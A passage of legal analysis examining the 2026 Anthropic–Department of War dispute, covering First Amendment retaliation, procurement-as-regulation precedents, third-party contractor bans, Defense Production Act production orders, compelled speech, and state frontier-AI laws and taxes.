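If the Ninth Circuit hears an appeal from Lin's judgment, the comparison will probably be central. The government would need the judges to treat the posts as loose talk around a genuine security decision, as the D.C. Circuit did. Officials made that harder by saying so much. Calvert (2026) argues in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that they could have simply ended the contract, but instead exposed their hostility in unnecessary posts. A more careful administration could have the same motive and leave much less evidence.

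### Dropped for the terms or for stating them

A supplier with usage restrictions often publishes them, and its refusal to change them may become news. If the government then drops the supplier, a court has to work out whether the terms or the publicity caused the decision. The court can imagine a second supplier that has the same terms but never speaks in public. If the government would have treated that supplier the same way, the speech did not affect the decision.

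Suppose a company sells a model to the Department under a ban on autonomous strikes, and the Department asks it to accept "all lawful uses". The company declines in a private email and says nothing to the press. If the Department ends the contract, the company has almost no retaliation claim. The email may count as protected speech, because Lin treated Anthropic's private explanations as protected, but the Department ended the contract because of the refusal and would have done so however the company worded it. If officials also label the company a security risk, it can challenge the label under the supply chain statutes or the due process clause.

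If the company gives the same refusal in a press statement, the Department should still be able to end the contract, since it would also have dropped a company that refused quietly. Otherwise any supplier that expected to lose its contract could protect itself by speaking to the press, which is the problem the Court wanted to avoid in *Mt. Healthy*. The Department may lose if it imposes further penalties, because it then has to show that it would have imposed each one on a company that refused quietly.

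This second situation is close to Anthropic's. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that a company that stayed silent would have faced the same measures, while Michael's memorandum suggests that it might not have. The Department's treatment of other suppliers can't settle the matter, because Hegseth had told Anthropic that none of them had raised such concerns. Under Lin's test, the government has to prove what it would have done, so this uncertainty counts against it.

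The claim is much stronger if the company accepts the new clause and then criticises it. For example, the company might sign, deliver the model, and publish an article arguing that Congress should ban the military from profiling Americans with purchased data. If the Department cancelled the contract a week later, it couldn't cite a refusal as the reason, so the company would be in much the same position as Umbehr. The Department would have to find another reason for the cancellation or show under *Pickering* that the article harmed its work.

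The government's arguments in San Francisco moved Anthropic's case towards this third situation. The government's lawyers said it would distrust Anthropic whatever the contract allowed, so they had to explain what besides the company's criticism made it less trustworthy than a rival that had signed. They pointed to the CDC's refused prompts and one executive's question about a military operation, but Lin found neither sufficient.

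### Whether refusing a use is itself speech

The First Amendment probably does not protect the refusal itself, so Anthropic would need to prove a separate motive. In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf imagines a company that sells the National Park Service humane traps for moving wolves to new areas. The agency asks for the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses because it suspects that officials want to kill the wolves. If the government then penalises the company, it is punishing a refusal to participate, which Dorf does not consider speech. The company has moral reasons and may explain them publicly, but the same is true of many business decisions.

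The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Some law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the ban on openly gay people serving, and Congress threatened their universities' federal funding. The Court upheld the law, partly because keeping recruiters away conveyed a message only if the schools also explained why. A usage restriction that forbids autonomous strikes might likewise reflect a moral objection, a fear of lawsuits or doubts about the software, and nobody could tell which from the restriction alone.

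Dorf says Anthropic could still win by proving that officials acted because of its other speech, and he regards the officials' posts as close to an admission. He also notes that an AI model, unlike a trap, is made partly out of expression. Özden (2026) builds on this point in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, arguing that the government could not make Anthropic train a model on values the company rejects. In a brief described by Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, lawyers for the Cato Institute make a related claim about design choices.

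These arguments are mainly about compelled speech, which makes them fit a demand for a new model better than a demand for a new contract. Özden assumes that Anthropic could have satisfied the Department only by rewriting the principles it uses to train Claude. But according to Parloff, Harlow said at the July hearing that the Department had never asked for a special model and only wanted to use the product without outside limits. If so, Anthropic could have met the demand by changing its usage policy.

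The retaliation rule would not do much for a company that refuses a government demand and says little about it, because the government would be punishing the refusal and not speech. The company would depend on the limits in the procurement and supply chain statutes. In October Anthropic told the full D.C. Circuit that the panel's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

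Anthropic made two other First Amendment arguments, which Lin did not decide. It argued that the government had discriminated against it because of the content and viewpoint of its speech. Hegseth's promise to move to a "more patriotic service" might support that claim, since it suggests that he was judging suppliers by their opinions. Anthropic also invoked the separate right to petition the government, which protects people who take their complaints directly to officials. Lin had already ruled for Anthropic on retaliation for speech, so neither argument could have changed the result in her court.

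## Pressure on a supplier's other customers and on its conduct outside the contract

A retaliation claim depends on officials' motives, and two courts read the evidence of those motives differently. Another objection to the February measures depends much less on motive. A government needs a law to control how a supplier runs the rest of its business, or what the government's other suppliers buy for themselves, because being a customer doesn't give it that power.

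American courts worked out much of this distinction in disputes about unions. Congress has largely barred states from regulating labour relations, but states still have to hire builders and buy equipment from companies with employees.

### Labour conditions on public purchases

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc* (1986) concerned a state law that barred companies from selling to Wisconsin for three years if they had broken federal labour law three times in five years. In 1982 Wisconsin barred Gould, a manufacturer, because of violations by out-of-state divisions it no longer owned. Officials would sign no new contracts with the company until 1985. They also refused to buy other companies' products that contained Gould components.

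Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing how to spend its money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the state admitted it wanted to deter violations and because the ban applied automatically to every listed company. The Court called the scheme "tantamount to regulation" and said it interfered with federal labour law as much as a ban on private dealings with the same companies would have. Private customers could still boycott a company with a bad labour record, but the Court held government to a stricter standard because of its "unique position of power in our society".

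Seven years later, in *Boston Harbor*, the Court let a public body impose a demanding labour condition. A Massachusetts agency was under court order to clean up the harbour without interruption, a job expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years. It required every contractor to accept an agreement with the building unions, which included a ten-year promise not to strike and a rule that workers join a union within seven days, according to the opinion on FindLaw. An association of non-union builders sued and lost. The Court reasoned that a private developer could have made the same demand, that the agency had written the condition for one particular job, and that builders who disliked it could look for work elsewhere.

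In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order barring federal agencies from awarding contracts above $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced striking workers. The court found that the order conflicted with federal labour law, which allows the practice. Congress had recently failed to pass a bill banning it. Federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, or 22% of the workforce, so a condition on federal purchases could have much of the same effect as the bill.

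The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003). President George W. Bush had required contractors to post notices at all their facilities telling workers about their right not to join a union. The court classified this as regulation because it applied to procurement "across the board" and was not tailored to any particular setting. It upheld the requirement anyway, because it did not conflict with labour law and fell within the president's broad authority over purchasing. Gregory Katsas, who represented the government in that case, later became a judge and wrote the September 2026 opinion against Anthropic.

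So a purchasing rule can be regulation and still be lawful. Officials can't defend such a rule just by citing a customer's freedom to choose. They have to show that they had authority to make it and that it doesn't conflict with other law. An AI company can't rely on these cases directly, because Congress hasn't protected usage restrictions the way it protected an employer's right to replace strikers. But the cases help show when a government is no longer acting as a customer.

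### Terms for the product and terms for the company

Constitutional law draws a similar line with its rule against unconstitutional conditions. The government may not offer a benefit on terms that require giving up a constitutional right it could not take away directly. The rule is hard to apply because nearly every contract restricts the supplier somehow. For example, a company paid to write an anti-smoking advertisement can't use the money to praise cigarettes, and nobody thinks this violates its freedom of speech.

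The Supreme Court tried to separate the two situations in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress was funding organisations that fought HIV abroad. It forbade them to spend the money on promoting the legalisation of prostitution and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups that sued accepted the spending rule but challenged the policy requirement, partly because they feared losing the cooperation of the sex workers they worked with.

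They won six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. An organisation could pay for a campaign privately and keep federal money out of it, but it could not hold one official belief during federal work and the opposite belief the rest of the time. Roberts admitted the line is not always clear.

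Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a government may choose partners who share its aims. He thought nobody could reasonably complain if the United States refused to distribute food aid through Hamas, however efficiently Hamas delivered it. The Department could similarly argue that it wants suppliers who believe in its mission. Under the majority's approach, the Department can still demand full performance of the contract, but it is much harder for it to require that suppliers agree with it.

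An "all lawful uses" clause passes this test fairly easily because it covers what the Department does with a model it has paid for. Anthropic could have signed it, kept the two restrictions in its contracts with everyone else, and continued to argue that Congress should ban both uses. It already had a separate usage policy for Department work, so it would not have had to change its commercial terms.

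Hegseth ordered the "all lawful uses" clause into every Department contract for AI services, but that doesn't make it regulation, because the clause concerns the Department's own use of what it buys. This sort of breadth was a sign of regulation in *Chao*, where Bush's notices concerned how employers treated their own staff at all their facilities. A large company that offers all its suppliers the same standard terms isn't regulating them, even if many feel they have to accept.

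Demands about training are less clear-cut. Anthropic could afford to build Claude Gov as a separate product, but a small developer might have only one model, so a Department specification would determine what all its customers got. Government specifications often have this effect on ordinary goods, so it probably wouldn't make the specification unlawful. A court should be more suspicious if officials rejected a separate government version and insisted on changes to the one sold to the public.

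Some invented contract terms show where the line would probably fall.

| Term the Department might demand | What it controls | Probable legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The Department may use the supplied model for any lawful purpose | The product | Ordinary purchasing term |
| A contractor may not use Claude in the radar software it is writing for the Navy | The product | Ordinary purchasing term |
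| An AI supplier must drop its surveillance restriction for all customers, including private ones | The supplier's other sales | Regulation, needing legal authority |
| An AI supplier must publicly endorse autonomous weapons | The supplier's speech | Unconstitutional condition |
| A contractor may not use Claude anywhere in its business | The contractor's other purchases | Regulation, needing legal authority |

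### The order to military contractors

Hegseth's third-party ban went further than the last row of the table, because "any commercial activity" with Anthropic covers selling to it as well as buying from it. Amazon and Google both work for the Department and rent Anthropic the computers on which it trains and runs Claude. Read literally, the order would have made each of them choose between keeping the Department as a customer and keeping Anthropic.

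In 2018 Congress passed a law with some of this reach. It barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, even where the use has nothing to do with government work. Huawei sued, and a federal court in Texas upheld the law in 2020. The ruling supports the general principle that a government may consider a contractor's other purchases, but the case also shows that officials normally get such a power from Congress. The law also covers only the use of particular equipment and doesn't forbid contractors from doing all business with Huawei.

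Hegseth had no comparable statute, since § 3252 only lets the Department keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that his order to contractors had no statutory basis, and it did not defend the order's legality. It argued instead that Judge Lin should not take the post literally. According to the government, Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no authority to issue, so there was no final decision for a court to review.

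Lin didn't accept this. A cabinet secretary had announced a rule "effective immediately", called his decision final and never withdrawn it. At the hearing in March, the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against this part of the post. If courts could not review orders that officials had no power to make, the least lawful orders would be the hardest to challenge.

She also explained how the Department could enforce a ban that had no legal force. It has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could stop giving work to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. It wouldn't need to fine anyone or even mention the ban, and a company that lost a bid would struggle to prove why. Several law firms sent alerts suggesting that clients who worked for the Department might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

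Lin ruled that the third-party ban exceeded Hegseth's authority. This may be the hardest part of her judgment to overturn, because it doesn't depend on his motives or on whether Anthropic was dangerous. On appeal, the government would have to revive the argument that the post was not a final decision, or find a legal basis for the ban after conceding that there is none.

### The order to every agency

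Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products looks more like purchasing. The head of a corporate group can tell every subsidiary to drop a supplier, and nobody would call that regulation. A president has statutory authority to set purchasing policy for the executive branch. In *Chao*, the D.C. Circuit required only that such a policy be linked closely enough to economical and efficient procurement. It accepted Bush's explanation that workers who know their rights are more productive, though it admitted that the link "may seem attenuated".

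Trump did not offer an explanation of that kind. His post cited no purchasing statute and claimed no savings, and it applied to agencies with no part in the dispute. A Treasury official who uses Claude to summarise letters, for example, does not need a model that can run autonomous weapons. Wisconsin's ban on Gould also covered only the state's own purchases, but the Supreme Court treated it as a penalty because it had so little to do with what the state was buying.

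Anthropic challenged the government-wide ban under 5 U.S.C. § 558, which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless the law authorises it. The agencies' internal messages were hard to reconcile with their defence that this was routine housekeeping. State Department staff, for example, were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor, "per POTUS". Lin held that such instructions were orders with legal consequences, since Anthropic lost the agency as a customer and could not seek its business in future. They were not "authorized by law" because they carried out a directive that violated the company's First Amendment and due process rights. Nine agencies lost on this claim, including the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and the Department itself.

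The § 558 ruling therefore depends on the constitutional ones. Its reasoning would fail if an appeals court decided that the government had neither retaliated against Anthropic nor denied it due process. Lin did not hold that a president may never tell the whole executive branch to stop using a product.

Anthropic argued that the President had violated the separation of powers because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him power to impose such a ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim, largely because of how the company had framed it. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a complaint that a president exceeded the powers a statute gave him is not, by itself, a constitutional claim. Anthropic had listed four procurement statutes as examples but had not sued for a breach of any of them, so it had to show that the President had clearly exceeded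 his own constitutional authority. Its few passing references to Congress's control of spending were not enough to show this.

Another supplier might do better by basing its case on a particular statute. In *Reich*, too, the trial judge had refused to review the president's order because of *Dalton*, and the D.C. Circuit reversed. When the government asked for a rehearing, the court pointed out that the government had conceded that a president could not issue an order that conflicts with a prohibition in another statute, according to FindLaw. The laws Anthropic mentioned would be a reasonable place to start. They generally require open competition and let agencies exclude a particular company for limited reasons, such as keeping a second source of supply in business.

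### The commercial damage

Much of the evidence of harm comes from Anthropic's own executives, but the government did not dispute what happened before the March injunction. Defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude, and many were looking for ways to stop. More than 100 business customers contacted the company and expressed what an executive described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Investors raised similar concerns. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and was not involved in the dispute.

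Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Some members had included work done with Claude in products they sold to the government, and did not know which rules now applied to that work. A cautious contractor would probably drop Anthropic well before anyone ordered it to.

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they came back into force, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Department by 50 to 100 percent. The top of that range is plausible, because if every military contractor had obeyed Hegseth's order as written, none of them could have paid Anthropic anything.

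The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but it relied on news reports from April and June 2026, after Lin's injunction. The order of 26 March delayed the injunction by seven days (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), so the bans had been in force for about five weeks when it took effect. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, which suggests that it could manage without the bans.

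Total revenue is also the wrong test of a forecast about defence customers, because a fast-growing company can lose most of one market and still expand. But the government's reply somewhat weakens the claim of reputational damage. The § 4713 designation stayed in place throughout the spring and evidently didn't stop the company from growing. This suggests that customers worried less about the official label than about orders telling them whom they could deal with.

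Some of the worry remains because the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in a statement that the decision "should alarm any government contractor" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). CCIA had supported Anthropic in both courts, so this is an ally's opinion rather than a measurement of the risk.

### Insurers and law firms' clients

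Officials had pressured a critic's business partners before. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of trying to cut it off from insurers after a 2018 school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations by Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider how dealing with such groups could harm their reputations.

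The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not use government power to coerce them into punishing the group's speech. The Court reached this conclusion even though some of the insurers had broken New York law. By the same reasoning, the Department could not use its freedom to choose contractors to isolate a critic.

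Hegseth issued his order in public, so Anthropic had more direct evidence of coercion than the NRA, which relied on a private conversation and some carefully worded letters. The harder question for Anthropic was whether he was punishing speech or a refusal to sign, and *Vullo* doesn't settle that. The NRA never recovered damages from Vullo, because an appeals court decided in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold her personally liable. That kind of immunity doesn't prevent an injunction, which is what Anthropic wanted.

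The executive orders against law firms are a closer comparison, because they worked through government contracts. In 2025 Trump targeted several firms over their clients, their past cases and lawyers they had employed. In his order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, he told agencies to make contractors disclose any business they did with the firm, even if it was unrelated to their government work. He then told agencies to end contracts for which the firm had provided any service, as far as the law allowed. This gave companies with large federal contracts a reason to hire different lawyers.

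Hegseth's order was broader on its face, since it prohibited the outside business rather than just requiring contractors to report it. The government did have a stronger initial case against Anthropic, because it had a real disagreement with the company about a product it was buying, whereas its complaint against the law firms had little to do with anything they sold it. That disagreement gives the Department a good reason to stop using Claude, but it doesn't explain why an aircraft manufacturer should stop using it in its payroll office.

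Some firms made deals to avoid such orders or have them lifted. Paul Weiss, for example, promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and each won a permanent injunction from a different federal judge in Washington in May and June 2025.

The government appealed all four decisions to the D.C. Circuit. In early March 2026, the same week that Hegseth designated Anthropic, it asked to drop the appeals, then decided a day later to continue them.

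## Compulsory powers: production orders, regulation and tax

The measures described so far affect only companies that have government contracts or customers with government contracts. A state can also regulate or tax companies without these ties, or order them to produce something. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a production order under the Defense Production Act, as an alternative to designating it a security risk.

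### A Korean War law with an expiry date

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The original Act had seven titles and included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

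Most of the Act's provisions are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and a defence law passed that December extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap budget law then extended them to 11 December 2026, according to the committee text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Both houses passed that law by large majorities, and it took effect on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The temporary provisions are therefore in force in early December 2026, but will lapse within days unless Congress renews them.

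The administration has used the Act heavily this year, mostly to spend money. In October the Energy Department announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and it had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Those payments go to willing companies, but Hegseth's threat concerned Title I, which the government can also use on unwilling ones.

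### What a production order requires

Under Title I, the government can mark an order as "rated", which puts it ahead of a company's other work. A bearing manufacturer, for example, may have to fill an order for fighter jet parts before an earlier order from a tractor company. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and lets the Defense Department rate its own orders. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all with companies that want the business.

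The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get what it needs without causing serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute's wording ties them to control of the general market, so an order to one company for one product would probably not require them.

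A company must accept a rated order unless the Commerce Department's rules allow it to refuse. It has to turn down an order that it can't fill by the delivery date, and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may turn down an order if it doesn't supply the item, or if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale or payment. It can also ask the department for a hardship exception, but normally has to comply while it waits. The rules do not list a moral objection as a ground for refusal.

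The government pays for what it orders. The supplier may not charge more or set stricter terms than it does for comparable unrated orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large AI company would worry more about an injunction, because disobeying one is contempt of court.

The Act also protects a company that fails to meet other customers' orders because it is complying. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a jury's award of about $24.5 million to an airline whose new jets had arrived late, partly because the manufacturer could be excused for delays caused by prioritizing Vietnam War production. The court applied this protection even where officials had requested priority informally.

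### An order for Claude without the restrictions

The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether such an order could apply to Anthropic depends on what the government demands. The simpler demand would be for the existing Claude Gov models under a contract with no usage restrictions.

The government has a reasonable case for this. The Act lets the president require any capable company to accept and perform a contract that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Anthropic was plainly capable, since it had already supplied Claude Gov, and removing the two restrictions would have required no engineering work because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Act has also been applied to unwilling sellers before. In early 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used it, along with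 other powers, to make gas companies keep supplying a Californian utility that the companies feared could not pay.

Anthropic could reply that the Act allows forced acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". The Department already had Claude and wanted different terms, so the dispute was over what the contract permits rather than whose order comes first.

Anthropic could also base a refusal on its regularly established terms of sale, which had always included the two restrictions for the Department. The government would probably answer that the rule covers terms such as price and payment, not limits on military use. That reading is hard to apply to software, because a software licence consists largely of limits on use. But this ground for refusal comes from a regulation, so the Commerce Department could change the rule or issue a special directive to the company.

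AP reported in February that some experts considered this use of the Act unprecedented. Judges have recently been wary of presidents who claim new powers under old emergency laws. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a 1977 law allowing the president to "regulate" imports during an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. An order for Claude on its usual terms would be fairly easy to defend, but a court could uphold or reject one that also removed the restrictions.

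When it renews the Act, Congress could settle whether an order can rewrite a supplier's terms. The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised Hegseth's threat, and Warren said that the Act did not exist to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for five years and limit rated orders to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April. The limit is weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself. The Congressional Research Service lists no change in the bill that would settle the question of suppliers' terms.

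### An order to retrain the model

The government could stop refusals that come from Claude's training only by ordering a new version of the model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, interpreted Hegseth's threat as a threat to do this and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That may overstate what he wanted, since the government's lawyer later said the Department had never asked for a special model.

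Anthropic could object that it does not supply a version of Claude trained to carry out lethal strikes without a human decision. The government's best answer is that Anthropic already built Claude Gov for national security customers. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that adapting its models for the military is a service it doesn't perform. It would have to show that this adaptation is different enough to amount to another product.

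The closest precedent is from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Trump invoked the Act in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether the government could force an unwilling carmaker into a new line of business.

An order to retrain would also be difficult to enforce. The Act punishes only wilful violations, and it is much harder for a judge to tell whether engineers who objected to a task did their best to make a model good at it than whether a company has delivered a thousand working ventilators.

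### The steel mills

The government might instead try to take the model and have another company retrain it. Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953, so officials would need another source of authority. The Supreme Court has limited how far a president can rely on his own authority.

In April 1952, with a strike threatening steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Two statutes, one of them the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions. The government admitted it had not met those conditions but argued that the president's constitutional powers were enough. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants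 to stop strikes.

Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has done neither. An order that falls within Title I would have the strongest support. Taking Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be much harder to justify, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property and then let it lapse.

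The Military Selective Service Act might still authorize such a seizure. It lets a president place compulsory orders for articles the armed forces need, and take over the plant of a company that refuses, in return for fair compensation. This power does not expire with the Defense Production Act. However, Congress wrote it in 1948 with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether an AI model counts as an "article" and the computers that run it as a "plant".

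### The locked iPhone and compelled speech

An order to retrain Claude would resemble one Apple fought in 2016. A judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write new software to disable a feature that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong passcodes. It estimated this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

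The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple argued that Congress had never authorised courts to make a company weaken its own product. It also argued that because courts had recognised computer code as speech, the government could not compel Apple to write code that expressed a position it rejected. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no court ruled on the speech argument. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another judge refused a similar request because he thought Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so.

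Anthropic would have a weaker statutory argument than Apple did, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsory orders to companies. Its speech argument might be stronger, because Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written account of values and the model produces language, while Apple's software would have performed a narrow technical task. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would contain her own expression. Anthropic could argue that an order to write a different set of values and train Claude on them would similarly compel its expression.

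The government could answer that it wants a tool, not a statement. Nobody thinks the Department violates programmers' freedom of speech when it orders missile-guidance software, even though they write code. Officials using a specially ordered model would also know who had chosen its principles, so they would be unlikely to mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. This reply works well for a model that picks out ships in satellite images, but less well if the order requires Anthropic to teach Claude that autonomous killing is morally acceptable.

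If a court treated the order as compelled speech, the government would usually have to show that the order served a compelling interest and that no narrower measure would do. National security is such an interest, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers without these concerns. If any of them could do the work, the Department did not need to compel Anthropic.

If the government ordered Anthropic to supply its existing model without the restrictions, the company would not have to write anything new, so its better objections would come from the Act itself.

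### Essential and dangerous

Hegseth threatened either to subject Anthropic to a production order or to treat it as a danger to the country. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a production order would have meant the company was essential to national security, and cited this as one reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage.

Both descriptions can be true, because a country can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, and that dependence may itself make the supplier dangerous. For years the US military launched satellites on rockets with Russian RD-180 engines. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted new purchases but allowed some to continue because the military had no replacement ready. A government in that position can reasonably require a supplier's help while it looks for a replacement.

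This would explain Hegseth's threat if the Department feared that Anthropic would refuse to supply the next version of Claude, since an order to supply it would have been a sensible response. But if the Department feared that Anthropic would hide a fault in that version, the order would have made things worse by giving a company it suspected of sabotage another opportunity and a grievance. The threat therefore fits Judge Katsas's reasoning, which relied on Anthropic's control over future versions, better than it fits the government's later warnings about secret changes.

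It still raises a problem under § 4713, because an official who believes he can order a supplier to deliver what he needs has at least one alternative to exclusion to consider. The government could reply that forcing a company to work is more intrusive than excluding it, and for the company that is probably true. The administration apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, as Lawfare reported, and chose the designation.

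### Regulation

A production order can be addressed to a single company, but regulation usually covers everyone who meets a published description. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who warn of such dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

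New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

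These laws bind a developer even if it has never sold anything to the states that passed them, so it cannot avoid them by refusing government work. A company that dislikes the rules has to challenge them in court, stay below the thresholds or keep out of the market. But it knows its duties in advance, its rivals have the same ones, and the California attorney general has to bring a case in court before the company owes a penalty. Anthropic had none of these protections when Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on 27 February.

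Regulation does not necessarily cost a company more than losing the government's business. The maximum fines are tiny compared with the revenue Anthropic expected to lose under the February measures.

None of the three laws makes a developer sell to the military or give up a usage restriction. Congress could try to pass one that does, for instance by requiring every frontier model developer to let the Department use its model for any lawful purpose. Developers could still raise the compelled speech objection and demand compensation. But they would have had a chance to argue against the bill, and Anthropic could not complain that officials had singled it out.

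A general law can still be enforced selectively. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of roughly 80 non-Chinese applicants. The Supreme Court held that this violated the constitution, even though the ordinance did not mention race. An attorney general who enforced an AI law only against developers that had criticised the governor would face a similar objection, as well as a retaliation claim.

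### Tax

An ordinary tax puts less pressure on a company's policies than a lost contract does, even though it takes money the company already has rather than money it hoped to earn. This is because the amount of tax does not depend on those policies.

The loss of a contract can give an AI company a reason to change its usage policy even when the loss is much smaller than the company's tax bill. Suppose a company makes a taxable profit of $1 billion. At the federal rate of 21%, it owes $210 million, whether or not it sells to the Department and regardless of its usage policy. If it loses a $200 million contract on which it expected a 10% profit, it forgoes $20 million, less than a tenth of the tax. But it might have kept the contract by dropping a usage restriction, which would not have reduced the tax on the same profit.

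A legislature can turn a tax into a penalty by linking the tax to conduct it wants to stop. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax of 10% of annual profits on companies that knowingly employed children. A company owed the full amount even if it employed only one child for one day, and owed nothing if it hadn't known the child's age. The Court concluded that Congress was punishing child labour, which the Court did not then allow Congress to regulate directly.

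The Court applied similar reasoning in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) but reached the opposite result. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment with their tax return. A majority held that Congress's power to regulate commerce did not let it order people to buy insurance, because that power covers only people already engaged in commerce. But a different majority upheld the payment as a tax, which people could lawfully choose to pay instead of buying insurance. The payment was usually far cheaper than insurance and did not depend on guilty intent, and the tax authority collected it without criminal prosecution.

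A tax of 10% of profits on any AI developer that knowingly refused an "all lawful uses" clause would look much more like the child labour tax, because it would be severe, unrelated to the size of the refused contract, and conditional on a deliberate choice. Congress has wider powers over the economy now than it did in 1922, so calling the tax a penalty would not automatically make it invalid. But the government would then have to defend it as a punishment for refusing to sell, which would raise free speech and due process problems.

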